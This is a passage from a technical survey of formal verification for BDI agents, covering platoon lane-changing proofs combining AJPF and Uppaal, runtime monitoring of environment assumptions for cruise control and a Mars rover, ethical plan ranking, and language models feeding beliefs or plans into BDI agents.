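`+!joining(X,Y) : {B join_agreement(X,Y), ~B changed_lane} ← +!speed_contr(0), +!steering_contr(0), perf(changing_lane(1)), *changed_lane`

The body sets both controls to manual, starts the lane change and waits until the agent believes the change is complete. The main safety property is that f3 never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed. With shorter names, it is

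□(G(f3, join) → (¬D(f3, change_lane) W B(f3, agreed)))

Here D means that the agent performs an action, and p W q ("p unless q") means that p holds until q comes true, or forever if q never does.

The guard includes the belief that the leader has agreed, but this does not guarantee the property. Gwendolen tests the guard only when it selects the plan, and the lane change comes several reasoning cycles later. If the leader withdrew its agreement in between, the agent could still start the manoeuvre, which would violate the formula. AJPF can find such a run only if the environment model allows the leader to withdraw its agreement.

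Kamali and colleagues also print a simpler formula, for runs on which the agreement never arrives:

□(G(f3, join) ∧ ¬B(f3, agreed)) → □¬D(f3, change_lane)

This formula is much weaker. If f3 starts to change lane and the agreement arrives a second later, the premise is false, so the formula is still true. The published properties about switching to automatic speed and steering all have this weaker form, although the team notes that W would work for them too.

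### What each checker examines

Uppaal works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. A transition can carry a condition such as "at most three seconds after the request". In principle, one could define a single logic for time, beliefs and intentions and build a checker for it. Kamali and colleagues decided against this, partly because they wanted to check the agent's real code and AJPF was far too slow to run a whole platoon. They divided the work as follows:

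| | AJPF | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | the real Gwendolen code of one vehicle | all the agents, but only their inputs and outputs |
| Everything else | an over-approximation without timing | timed automata |
| Example of a property | a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed | if a vehicle has received the leader's agreement, the vehicle it will join in front of has made room |

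Neither example is enough alone, because a vehicle could wait correctly for an agreement that the leader sends too early, or it could ignore a leader that behaves perfectly.

### The combination theorem

For two vehicles, the whole system is

S = V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms ‖ A₂ ‖ V₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the agents, V₁ and V₂ are the vehicles' controls and surroundings, Comms is the communication between the vehicles, and ‖ means that the parts run in parallel. A prime marks a simplified part: V₁′, V₂′ and Comms′ have no timing, and A₁′ and A₂′ have no beliefs or intentions. Let φₐ be the properties of the agents and φₜ the properties that involve timing. The theorem says that if

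- (a) V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ,
- (b) V₂′ ‖ A₂ ‖ Comms′ ⊨ φₐ, and
- (c) V₁ ‖ A₁′ ‖ Comms ‖ A₂′ ‖ V₂ ⊨ φₜ,

then S ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ. (The symbol ⊨ means that the system on the left satisfies the property on the right.) AJPF establishes (a) and (b), and Uppaal establishes (c).

The proof starts with the agents. Removing a time limit, such as changing "a reply arrives within three seconds" to "a reply eventually arrives", keeps every existing run and allows more. So every run of V₁ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms is also a run of V₁′ ‖ A₁ ‖ Comms′. By (a), φₐ holds on all runs of the latter, and therefore on all runs of the former. The same argument works for the second vehicle, using (b).

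The next step in the proof is to combine the two vehicles. Each property in φₐ concerns the beliefs, goals and actions of a single agent. The other vehicle can affect that agent only through messages, and Comms′ must already allow every message that vehicle might send. So φₐ still holds in S.

By (c), the timing property φₜ holds when the simplified agents replace the real ones. The agents' programs contain no timing constraints, so A₁ and A₁′ produce the same timed behaviour, as do A₂ and A₂′. Therefore φₜ still holds when the real agents are put back, and S satisfies both φₐ and φₜ. Kamali and colleagues say the result generalises easily to more vehicles.

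### What the theorem rests on

The first condition is that no property mixes time and belief. The property "Within five seconds, the vehicle believes that the one ahead is braking" belongs to neither φₐ nor φₜ, so the method cannot prove it, even though reaction times matter a great deal when vehicles are 5 metres apart.

The separation also leaves a small gap in proving the conclusion we most want, that no vehicle starts to change lane before there is room. AJPF's half of the proof refers to a belief in f3's memory, and Uppaal's half refers to a state of an automaton. Connecting them requires a separate claim, that f3 believes the leader has agreed only if the leader's message has arrived. This claim is very plausible, since the belief comes from the message.

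Second, the agents must take no significant time to decide. Kamali and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the agents' internal computation is fast. The assumption is reasonable for a short list of Gwendolen plans when a lane change takes about 20 seconds.

The third condition is that the simplified agents have the same inputs and outputs as the code. In 2016 the team built these agents by hand as automata. They then wrote temporal formulas describing the automata's behaviour and used AJPF to check that the agent code satisfies them. This check can catch behaviour that the code has and the automata lack, which Uppaal would miss, but it covers only what the chosen formulas describe.

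By 2017 they had an algorithm for most of the job. AJPF produced a graph of the agent's behaviour with 1,396 states. The algorithm deleted all internal beliefs and intentions, removed the 650 states that were then empty, and repeatedly merged equivalent states until 34 remained. The final automaton, with 29 states, was still made by hand. AJPF records a state at the end of a reasoning cycle, when a new belief and an action may appear together, but Uppaal needs a separate step for each. Someone also had to add the timing.

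Finally, V₁′, V₂′ and Comms′ must be over-approximations, which they were not in the first attempt. The environment model always reported a successful lane change when the agent asked for one, so AJPF never examined what the agent does when a lane change fails. The agent had no suitable plans for that case, which the team discovered in a driving simulator. With the satellites, by contrast, model checking found the missing plans after testing.

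The models still leave out communication failures. Kamali and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a platoon with unreliable communication dissolves. However, the agent code they verified does not include the procedure for dissolving the platoon.

### Twelve hours, three seconds and no result

That procedure was one of two the team tried to add. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves it if the delay is permanent. With both in the agent's program, AJPF could not verify any property. The verified agent therefore handles ordinary joining and leaving, but the emergencies in which a wrong decision might do the most harm remain unchecked.

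Checking the agent without these procedures took around 12 hours, according to the 2016 version. The journal version gives about 20 minutes, although its conclusion still mentions 12 hours for some properties. For the shorter check, the team allowed only combinations of percepts and messages that could arise in practice, because generating them at random would have been infeasible. They acknowledge that the result does not cover completely unexpected inputs.

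Uppaal needed less than 3 seconds for a leader and three other vehicles. It was so fast mainly because joining and leaving happen in a fixed sequence and the leader deals with one request at a time. It proved, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. (These limits don't match the published durations of 20 ± 5 seconds for a lane change and 10 ± 5 for each of the other steps, which would allow a vehicle to join in 30 seconds. They would fit if each step took between its nominal time and ten seconds longer.)

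The lane change was an assumption until Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, added a controller for it. A vehicle first claims space in the next lane, much as a driver signals. It may turn the claim into a reservation only if the claimed space overlaps no other vehicle's claim or reservation. A reservation includes the vehicle's braking distance. Kamali, Linker and Fisher used an existing proof in the theorem prover Isabelle to conclude that reservations never overlap, provided that every vehicle keeps its distance and follows the same lane-changing rule. These conditions also apply to vehicles outside the platoon, whose human drivers may not meet them.

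They extended the theorem to cover space as well as time and decisions, and did not run AJPF again, because the agent's interface to the rest of the vehicle stayed the same. This saves time, since a single run may take hours. But they say in one place that the agent code is unchanged and in another that it needed minor changes. AJPF's proofs apply only to the exact program it ran, so even a minor change requires a new check.

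Unlike assume-guarantee reasoning, their method models the whole system and changes only the level of detail. This avoids having to work out what each component guarantees, but the checker has more states to search.

### Exporting the state graph to Spin and Prism

The platoon's algorithm started from a graph that AJPF already builds. As it runs, AJPF numbers the program's states and records whether the beliefs, goals and actions in the property hold in each one. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster write this graph to a file that another model checker can read. In the first stage, AJPF builds the graph from the real program, and in the second, Spin or Prism checks the property.

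They tested the method on an agent that leads a formation of satellites. The basic property was that the leader never believes something bad has happened, and they made it longer by adding premises, such as that a satellite which has been told its position eventually takes it up:

| Premises | AJPF alone | AJPF and Spin together | Spin's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 21 s | 4 s |
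| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 9 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 37 s | 7 s |
| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 29 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 22 min 10 s | 16 s |
| 5 | failed | 22 min 27 s | 24 s |

For a single property, the export saves practically no time, because almost all the work goes into building the graph. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier paper, had claimed efficiency gains, especially for complex properties. The export saves substantial time when one graph is used for several properties. The last row's graph contains everything the other five properties mention, so AJPF and Spin could check all six in about 23 minutes, whereas AJPF alone took 80 minutes for the first five.

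In the last row, AJPF ran out of call-stack memory while building the property's automaton. The most useful check on the single satellite had failed at the same stage, so the export removes one serious obstacle. It would probably not have made the platoon's emergency procedures possible to verify, since AJPF still has to explore the whole program, including the rest of any run it could previously have abandoned once an "eventually" property came true. Certification would also require qualifying a second tool.

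Prism adds probabilities. Dennis and colleagues wrote a Java class that represents random choices in the environment model and makes AJPF explore every option and label it with its probability. In their example, a small unmanned aircraft has a radar that detects an approaching aircraft 90% of the time. AJPF alone can prove that the agent eventually takes evasive action if it believes a collision is coming, but this would be true however bad the radar was. Prism calculated the probability that the aircraft takes evasive action whenever a collision is coming, whether or not the agent believes it. The result, 0.9, is just the radar's detection rate, so it mainly confirms that the translation works. But it is a first step towards the probabilistic theorems that the satellite researchers wanted.

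### Taxis and road junctions

Other studies of Gwendolen road vehicles used simpler settings. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, programmed a taxi that moves on a grid. They proved that if a collision is unavoidable, the taxi chooses to hit an obstacle that would cause low damage, or moderate damage if there is no low-damage option. The check covered 25,465 states, but only one ride past three obstacles in fixed positions. "Damage" means damage to the taxi, so the property allows the taxi to hit a pedestrian if doing so would cause the taxi little damage.

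A later version of the taxi avoids this choice. In *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alves, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), the taxi hands control to a human if it believes the human is ready. If not, it sounds an alarm and brakes for an unavoidable obstacle, or slows down in a harsh environment such as an icy road. One of the four properties is that the taxi always slows down if it believes the environment is harsh and the human is not ready. As written, this property is false when there is also an unavoidable obstacle, because the braking plan comes first in the program and braking is a different action from slowing down. The order of the plans gives the safer result, so the formula needs an exception.

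In *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) again combined Uppaal and AJPF, this time for three UK Highway Code rules on road junctions. They verified 18 properties of a timed design in Uppaal and 12 properties of the Gwendolen program in AJPF. Each AJPF property took 6 to 10 seconds to verify. One of them is that the car never enters the junction while it believes another road user is in the way. The researchers chose the time limits in the design themselves, because the Highway Code doesn't say how many seconds a driver should look or wait.

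They describe the two checks as "loosely coupled". Unlike the platoon researchers, they have no theorem connecting the design to the program. If the program allowed something the design did not, the 18 Uppaal results would still hold for the design but might not hold for the car.

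## Robots in hazardous places: checking the assumptions while the robot runs

A proof about a BDI agent holds only while the world behaves as the environment model allows. A model that supplies percepts at random allows almost everything, but it can make the check too slow to finish. Researchers therefore leave out combinations of percepts they consider unrealistic, as the platoon team did. If one of these combinations occurs on the road, the proof no longer applies, and nothing in the car detects this.

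Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, proposed writing the assumptions down once and using them both as AJPF's environment model and in a monitor that checks them while the agent runs. This is a form of runtime verification, which compares a running system with a formal specification. Because it examines only the current run, it needs much less computation than model checking and can continue after deployment.

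### One specification for the model and the monitor

Their example is a cruise control agent with four percepts: `safe` (it is safe to accelerate), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. After every action, 16 combinations are possible. The team assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10. The property was

□(B(car, safe) → □◇(B(car, safe) ∨ B(car, braking)))

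In words, once the car has believed that it is safe, it never stops returning to a state in which it believes either that it is safe or that it is braking. With all 16 combinations, AJPF needed 949 states and about 19 minutes to prove this. With the assumptions, it needed 355 states and less than 5 minutes. (Later accounts of the experiment give different totals but a similar saving.)

The team wrote the assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. An event is a percept appearing, a percept disappearing or the agent performing an action. One program turns the trace expression into Java code that supplies AJPF with only the permitted combinations. The monitor, written in Prolog, checks each event against the same expression as it arrives. It moves to the next state if the expression permits the event and otherwise reports a violation.

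This works only if the generated model and the monitor permit the same things, which the team has not proved. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) give a rule for generating percepts that requires exactly one of two incompatible percepts to be present. If the rule is taken literally, AJPF would never check the case where a driver has neither foot on a pedal, although the monitor would permit it. The rule may just be misprinted, and the one in a 2021 version doesn't have this problem.

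### A driver who accelerates at the wrong moment

The original cruise control accelerated only when that was safe, and it braked in unsafe conditions even if the driver was pressing the accelerator. The team removed these restrictions because many people think a car should not override its driver. The property was then false with random percepts, since a driver could keep accelerating in an unsafe situation and the car would never brake. AJPF could still prove the property under the assumption that drivers don't do this. The modified car could crash in a motorway simulator.

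Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, print the part of the monitor that checks this assumption. It has three states:

| State | Current percepts | Event that violates the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neither `safe` nor `driver_accelerates` | `driver_accelerates` appears |
| 2 | `safe` only | none |
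| 3 | both | `safe` disappears |

Suppose the road is clear, so `safe` appears and the monitor moves from state 1 to state 2. The driver accelerates (state 3) and then releases the accelerator (state 2). Another car pulls in ahead, `safe` disappears, and the monitor returns to state 1. If the driver now presses the accelerator again, the monitor reports a violation. The AJPF verification does not cover what the agent does after that violation.

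The last row of the table shows that the assumption is stronger than it seems. If the car in front brakes while the driver is accelerating, `safe` disappears and the monitor reports a violation, although the driver has done nothing new. This must happen often on a real motorway. The report is still correct, because the environment model also left this case out. A few test drives with the monitor would show the developers that their assumption was too strong.

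During testing, developers can respond to a violation by revising the assumption, generating a new model and repeating the proof. After deployment, Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human, switching to a fail-safe system, or having the system work out whether its current situation is safe, but they built none of these. For the car, handing control to a human makes little sense because the human caused the violation. Automatic braking would override the driver, which the modified program was supposed to avoid.

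A slow robot has better options when an assumption fails. For example, the inspection rover that Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues designed in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* abandons its mission and returns to its charger if it violates the assumptions about battery use.

### Four methods for one rover

A message between Earth and Mars takes 4 to 24 minutes, so a rover that made more of its own decisions could work much faster. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to an existing simulation of NASA's Curiosity. The agent drives the rover between waypoints A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint with high radiation and keep the mast and arm closed in strong wind.

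The simulation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. AJPF can check only the agent, so the team used other tools for the rest:

| Part of the system | Method | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | AJPF | Whenever the rover performs the action of moving to a waypoint, it eventually believes it is there. |
| The agent's response to sensor data | Dafny, a program verifier, applied to a model of the agent's decisions | The rover does nothing until its wheels, arm and mast are ready, and it is never at B while radiation there is too high. |
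| Messages to and from the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker, applied to a model based on the ROS code | Each command starts on the correct component, and a result eventually comes back. |
| Assumptions about the environment | ROSMonitoring, which places monitors between ROS nodes | The monitor checks that wind and radiation readings are positive, and that the rover treats conditions as fine when both are below 5. |

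Cardoso and colleagues report that the properties held, and they describe no bugs. The study is therefore evidence that these methods can work side by side on one robot, but it gives little indication of how many errors they would catch. The team used monitors partly because the ROS nodes were written in C++ or Python, and they considered it infeasible to verify such code directly.

Some of the results also depend on assumptions. The AJPF property would be false if percepts were random, because the rover might never arrive. Since the property held, either the environment model made every move succeed, or the agent added the belief that it had arrived by itself. In the Dafny model, the radiation at B decays over time, so the result probably does not cover a sudden rise while the rover is there.

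The four results do not together prove a theorem about the whole rover, and Cardoso and colleagues leave the task of linking them for future work. Dafny and the monitor are the most closely connected, because the monitor checks during operation whether the Dafny model's assumptions hold. Proving that a rover sent to A actually gets there would take several more steps. FDR4 shows that a result comes back, but the result could be that the move failed. AJPF shows that the rover eventually believes it is at A, but someone would still have to show that it believes this only after a successful move.

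Later work tried to join such results in two ways. Dennis describes assume-guarantee reasoning about a rescue rover, in which each component has a written contract. From these contracts, the researchers proved that if every planned route is too long for the battery, the rover eventually chooses a route to its charger, unless no such route exists. The contract for the agent that chooses the destination covers all positions, but AJPF had checked only a few specific ones.

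Bourbouh and colleagues instead used an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with each tool's results as evidence. Their case covers 28 requirements. An assurance case can include tests and engineering judgement as well as proofs, but people have to decide whether the argument is sound.

Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, in *Verification for space robotics*, suggest a rough measure of confidence in the whole system. For each of a rover's four components, they count how many of testing, simulation and formal methods apply. Their example scores 9 out of 12, or 75%. The score seems of little use, because a proof of something trivial counts as much as a proof that the rover never drives into a crater.

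### A mast that fails to open

In 2021, Ferrando and colleagues applied their method to a similar agent in the Curiosity simulation. Without assumptions, AJPF had to consider 256 combinations of the agent's eight percepts after every action, and it ran out of memory. With nine assumptions, it completed the proof in 51 seconds, exploring 10,438 states.

Four of the nine assumptions are that commands to open or close the mast or the arm always work. Machinery on Mars might fail, so the researchers made the mast fail in the simulation. The rover sent the command to open it, but the percept `mast(open)` never arrived. The monitor reported a violation when the rover sent its next command, which was to turn.

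The monitor took about 0.68 milliseconds per event, however long the rover had been running. But it has no clock, so it can't distinguish a mast that is slow to open from one that is stuck. It detected the problem only because the rover went on to another action. If the agent had waited for `mast(open)` before its next action, the monitor might never have reported anything.

### When the warning comes too late

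A monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. This is a serious problem for the car, because the driver is already accelerating towards an obstacle when the report arrives. A rover with a closed mast usually has more time to respond. The value of a warning depends on how much time is left before the violation does harm, and on whether the system has a safe response that doesn't rely on the failed assumption.

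A monitor between the agent and the hardware can prevent some harm by blocking the agent's commands, though it can't control the wind or a human driver. In the version of the rover study in *Verification for space robotics*, a monitor intercepts commands to the wheels and blocks any with a speed above 10 for turns or 15 for straight lines. The researchers chose these limits after testing. The same arrangement could have blocked the command to turn after the mast failed.

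Blocking a command can also put the agent in a situation that nobody has verified. In the published rover code, the percept `movement_completed` triggers each new stage of the patrol. A blocked command never produces this percept, so the rover would stand still indefinitely unless the agent received some other signal that the command was blocked. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that the agent could use the error to change its plan. Standing still is usually acceptable for a rover, but an aircraft would need another response.

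A robot can also react before an assumption fails. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that a robot should detect when it is in danger of leaving the conditions under which a regulator certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second slows to 10, for example, the agent could alert the operator or rely on other sensors. The inspection rover of Bourbouh and colleagues goes to recharge if its battery is too low to reach the next goal and then the charger. With this reserve, it will often still have enough power to get back if it starts using more than expected.

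A monitor of this kind never detects some false assumptions. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting `safe` on a blocked road and the driver accelerates, the sequence of percepts is normal, so the monitor reports nothing. Conversely, some violations are harmless. Ferrando and colleagues point out that pressing both pedals at once need not cause a crash, and they leave telling dangerous violations from harmless ones to future work.

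So the objection is right that a monitor cannot restore a proof's guarantee once the proof's assumptions have failed. The monitor can signal the system to stop relying on that proof, but this helps only if someone has prepared a response.

### A design for nuclear sites

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) proposes a design for robots that can explain their decisions. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell describe a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste, measures radiation and keeps its distance from the steel drums. A BDI agent makes the executive decisions, such as where to go next. Machine learning handles only narrower tasks, such as classifying images, and separate software controls the motors.

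The main reason for choosing a BDI agent is that both workers and the nuclear regulator have to trust the robot. The agent's beliefs and plans are explicit, so people can inspect them fairly easily and AJPF can verify the agent's choices. All information in the system goes to a "Central Executive", which consists of the agent and an Explainer that can use these beliefs and plans to explain the agent's decisions. If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer can answer that the agent believed an obstacle was on the way to B, and could add a camera image for the operator to check.

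An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint. The agent would try out the instruction without moving, and the Explainer would report, for instance, that the waypoint is too close to a drum. This would help inspectors who don't read temporal logic. However, each question tests only one instruction in one situation, whereas AJPF checks every situation in its model.

Gwendolen and AJPF already exist, but Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell leave the implementation of their proposed architecture to future work. Trying out instructions would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle. The design also lacks a monitor for the assumptions behind AJPF's proofs, though the Central Executive would be a natural place for one because it receives all the information. The two kinds of checking often remain separate in practice. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification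 and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) say that this separation produces fragmented safety arguments that cannot adapt when a system changes.

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell write the rover's plans in advance, but they expect the architecture to also work for agents that learn new plans, as long as both the agent and the Explainer can access those plans. The explanations might well carry over to such an agent, but AJPF's proofs would not, because each new plan changes the program.

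## Plans from outside the agent: ethical planners and language models around a BDI cycle

New plans can invalidate proofs about what an agent does, but a proof about how the agent chooses between plans can still hold if the method of choosing stays the same whatever the plans are. Researchers first tried this with unmanned aircraft, using an ordinary planner to generate the new plans.

An aircraft needs new plans when something happens that its programmers did not foresee. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis give the example of an aircraft that is certain to crash but can still steer towards a school, a field full of animals or a road. They prioritise saving humans, then animals, then property.

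### Choosing the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues extended Gwendolen into a language called Ethan. An Ethan agent starts with the plans its programmers wrote, which the team assumes are ethical and already verified against the Rules of the Air. It tries each plan only once for a given goal. When it runs out of plans, it requests new ones from an outside planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".

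Every concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a graver violation. To compare two plans, Ethan starts at the highest rank where either plan violates a concern. The plan with fewer violations at that rank is better. If they tie, Ethan compares them at the next rank down. Plans that tie at every rank count as equally ethical.

In one of the team's examples, an aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land. The planner returns three plans:

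| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with power lines | critical infrastructure (5 is the gravest rank; this is 4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people | people (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

Landing in the field with people is the worst plan because it is the only one with a violation at rank 5. The other two plans are equal at rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also endangers objects on the ground, which is a violation at rank 3. The agent therefore lands on the road.

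Under this rule, a single violation outweighs any number of less serious ones. The rule also ignores how likely or how large a violation is. A tiny risk to one person counts as worse than the certain destruction of a power line, and a plan that endangers one person gets the same label as a plan that endangers a hundred.

The planner receives the goal and the list of concerns but not their ranks, which Dennis and colleagues withheld to keep the agent's policy private. This also helps with verification, because the choice of plan happens in code that AJPF can run.

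### What AJPF proved about the choice

The team checked a different example, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three more plans. Turning left breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing carries the same risk, and also violates the 500-foot rule (rank 2) and endangers objects on the ground (rank 3). The agent turns left, but the intruder matches the turn, so the agent returns to base.

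AJPF let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. The team proved four formulas, one for each concern. With φ₃ for objects on the ground and φ₄ for aircraft, the third is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate([φ₃, φ₄]))

In words, if the chosen plan endangers objects on the ground, every untried plan endangers either objects on the ground or an aircraft. Checking each formula took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 states.

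The four formulas are weaker than the ordering rule. If the agent chose the emergency landing over returning to base, all four would still hold because both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the rule ranks returning to base higher. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

Such checks can catch mistakes in the ranks. In a third example, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, and the ranks in the published code are in the reverse order of those in the text. With the published code's ranks, the rule would send the aircraft straight ahead into a manned aircraft instead of left into the runway lights. This is probably an error in the printed code, since the team reports that the agent turned left. A formula like the ones above would catch it, because the more serious concerns are written directly into the formula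 and don't depend on the ranks.

No such formula can detect a wrong label. Suppose the planner overlooks the people in the field and labels that plan only with the 500-foot rule. The agent then lands among the people, and every formula about its choice remains true. The main claim of *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) is therefore that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The prototype's labels came from stand-in planners that the team wrote by hand for each example, so the work provides no evidence about how often a real planner would label plans correctly.

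A later check, in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024), covered more possible labels for a robot that can intercept a person walking towards danger. The robot ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF was run with three possible labels: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. The check showed that the robot endangers itself only if every other task violates one of the first two laws. This holds for any labels the robot might receive for two or three tasks, but the labels still have to be true.

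### A house that would not evacuate

The ethical rules may be wrong even when the labels and the program are correct. Dennis and Fisher found this with a smart home that had to evacuate its occupants at night because of a fire. The house applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad effect may not be the means to a good one.

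The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, for the electricity. People can leave only if they can see, and at night they can see only if the lights are on. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate. (In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, switching on the lights also breaks a second condition, that an action's intended consequences must not be bad.)

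Each number looks sensible, and a customer could easily have approved them all. Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected is not enough. They recommend also checking scenarios where everyone agrees on the right answer, such as always evacuating the house in a fire. They had already done this for an aircraft making an emergency landing. AJPF checked every combination of four landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft uses a public road only if there is no empty field. The developers could not agree on how to correct the house's behaviour, but they now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights rather than a means to the evacuation.

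### From a sentence to a belief

A language model could replace the planner, but it can also be used earlier in the reasoning cycle, where messages become beliefs. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, presents ChatBDI, which lets people talk to existing Jason agents in ordinary language without changing the reasoning cycle.

Suppose a user called Giacomo tells an agent called Maria that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens on December 15th. ChatBDI has already added plans to Maria's program that make her report her vocabulary, meaning the beliefs and triggers that occur in her memory and plans. The message then goes through four steps:

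1. A small model converts the sentence and each item of the vocabulary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and ChatBDI picks the closest item. If nothing is close enough, Giacomo sees a "not understood" message.
2. A language model decides whether the sentence states a fact, asks a question or requests an action.
3. It fills in the details, which gives `bid(flight, december, 15, paris, athens, 255)`.
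4. Maria receives this as a normal message from another agent. Because it states a fact, Jason adds it to her beliefs, which may trigger a plan. A request would have become a goal.

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation with a range of models on 229 sentences from ten domains, such as banking and cooking. ChatBDI found the right vocabulary item 82.9% of the time. The language models identified the type of message in 63.6% of cases and the exact content in 25.2%. They got both right in only 17.5%.

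These were small models running on a laptop, and the best identified the message type more than 90% of the time. Some content errors were only wrong capital letters or quotation marks, which ordinary code could repair. Larger models would probably do much better. But the test included only statements and questions, so it didn't measure how often a model mistakes a remark for a request. That could be the most harmful error because it gives the agent a new goal.

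A proof about Maria's plans can still hold if the environment model includes every message the translator might produce. For example, one could still prove that an auctioneer always accepts the highest bid it believes it has received. But that belief now depends on the language model's translation. If the model turns 255 into 2,550, the auctioneer awards the flight to a bid that nobody made, and the proven property still holds. The satellites' abstraction engine was also an unchecked translator, but an engineer could at least read the threshold it used to classify a thruster as broken.

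The possible messages are easier to list when the translator has fewer options. According to Gatti and colleagues, Frering and colleagues connected GPT-4o to a Jason agent in a system that interprets a single command, `goto(X,Y)`. A model checker could try every destination on a small map. ChatBDI works with any Jason program, but its translator can insert any price or name, so a checker could try only a selection of the possible messages. The check would also have to include the plans that ChatBDI adds to each agent. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that adding plans to a running agent may be a security problem in sensitive settings.

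### Matching plans written in English

ChatBDI agents still select plans by comparing symbols with symbols. *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024) replaces this comparison too. Its architecture, NatBDI, stores both beliefs and plans as English sentences. One of its plans is roughly: if your task is to get the metal pot, and you are in the kitchen and see that the cupboard is closed, then open the cupboard and take the metal pot.

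The agent acts in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. When it enters the kitchen, it receives a description of the room, splits it into sentences and replaces its old beliefs with them. It then looks for plans for its current task, and a language model specialised for inference checks whether the beliefs imply each plan's conditions. If they do, the agent carries out the plan's steps. If no plan applies, or the plan fails, the agent instead chooses actions using a policy it learned by trial and error.

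Ichida and colleagues report that even a few plans made the agent far better than agents that relied on learning alone. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) report in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* that this agent had 13 plans and scored up to 98% on certain subtasks.

The inference model follows everyday standards rather than strict logic. Ichida and colleagues give an example in which several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow more than expected, and the proposed conclusion is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most people would accept that conclusion, and so would the model, but the airlines might have seen the increases without reporting them. This tolerance lets the agent handle descriptions its programmers never saw. But if a plan's condition is "the operator has reported that the area is clear", the model could accept it as met when the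 area is clear but the operator hasn't reported it.

Suppose the vehicle that must stop for obstacles believes "a fallen tree is lying across the lane", and the stop plan's condition is "there is an obstacle". Without information about the inference model, a model checker has to consider both possible outputs, yes and no, for whether the belief satisfies the condition. On the run where the output is no, the stop plan doesn't apply and the vehicle may drive on. The proof could be made to succeed by defining "believes there is an obstacle" to mean that the inference model outputs yes. The vehicle then always stops when it has this belief, but the proof no longer guarantees that it stops for the tree.

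The order of steps within a plan is safer. The plan for the metal pot has the agent open the cupboard before taking the pot, whatever the inference model outputs. But this order is guaranteed only while the agent is following the plan, because the learned policy can take over and choose other actions. Proving that the agent never does something dangerous would require checking that policy separately or putting a filter between it and the environment.

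### Plans that a language model writes

Both systems still need someone to write the plans. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues have a language model write plans while the agent runs. Their example is an agent on a grid that has the goal `reach(home)` but no plans, and can see only the neighbouring squares.

Normally, the agent would drop the goal. Instead, it sends the language model a description of its goal, its beliefs, its available actions and the way BDI plans work. The answer comes back in a fixed format, which ordinary code turns into plans. In the example that Ciatto and colleagues give, there are three:

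- If the object is here, do nothing.
- If the object is in a neighbouring square, move there.
- If the object is not in sight, choose a random free direction, move, and try again to reach it.

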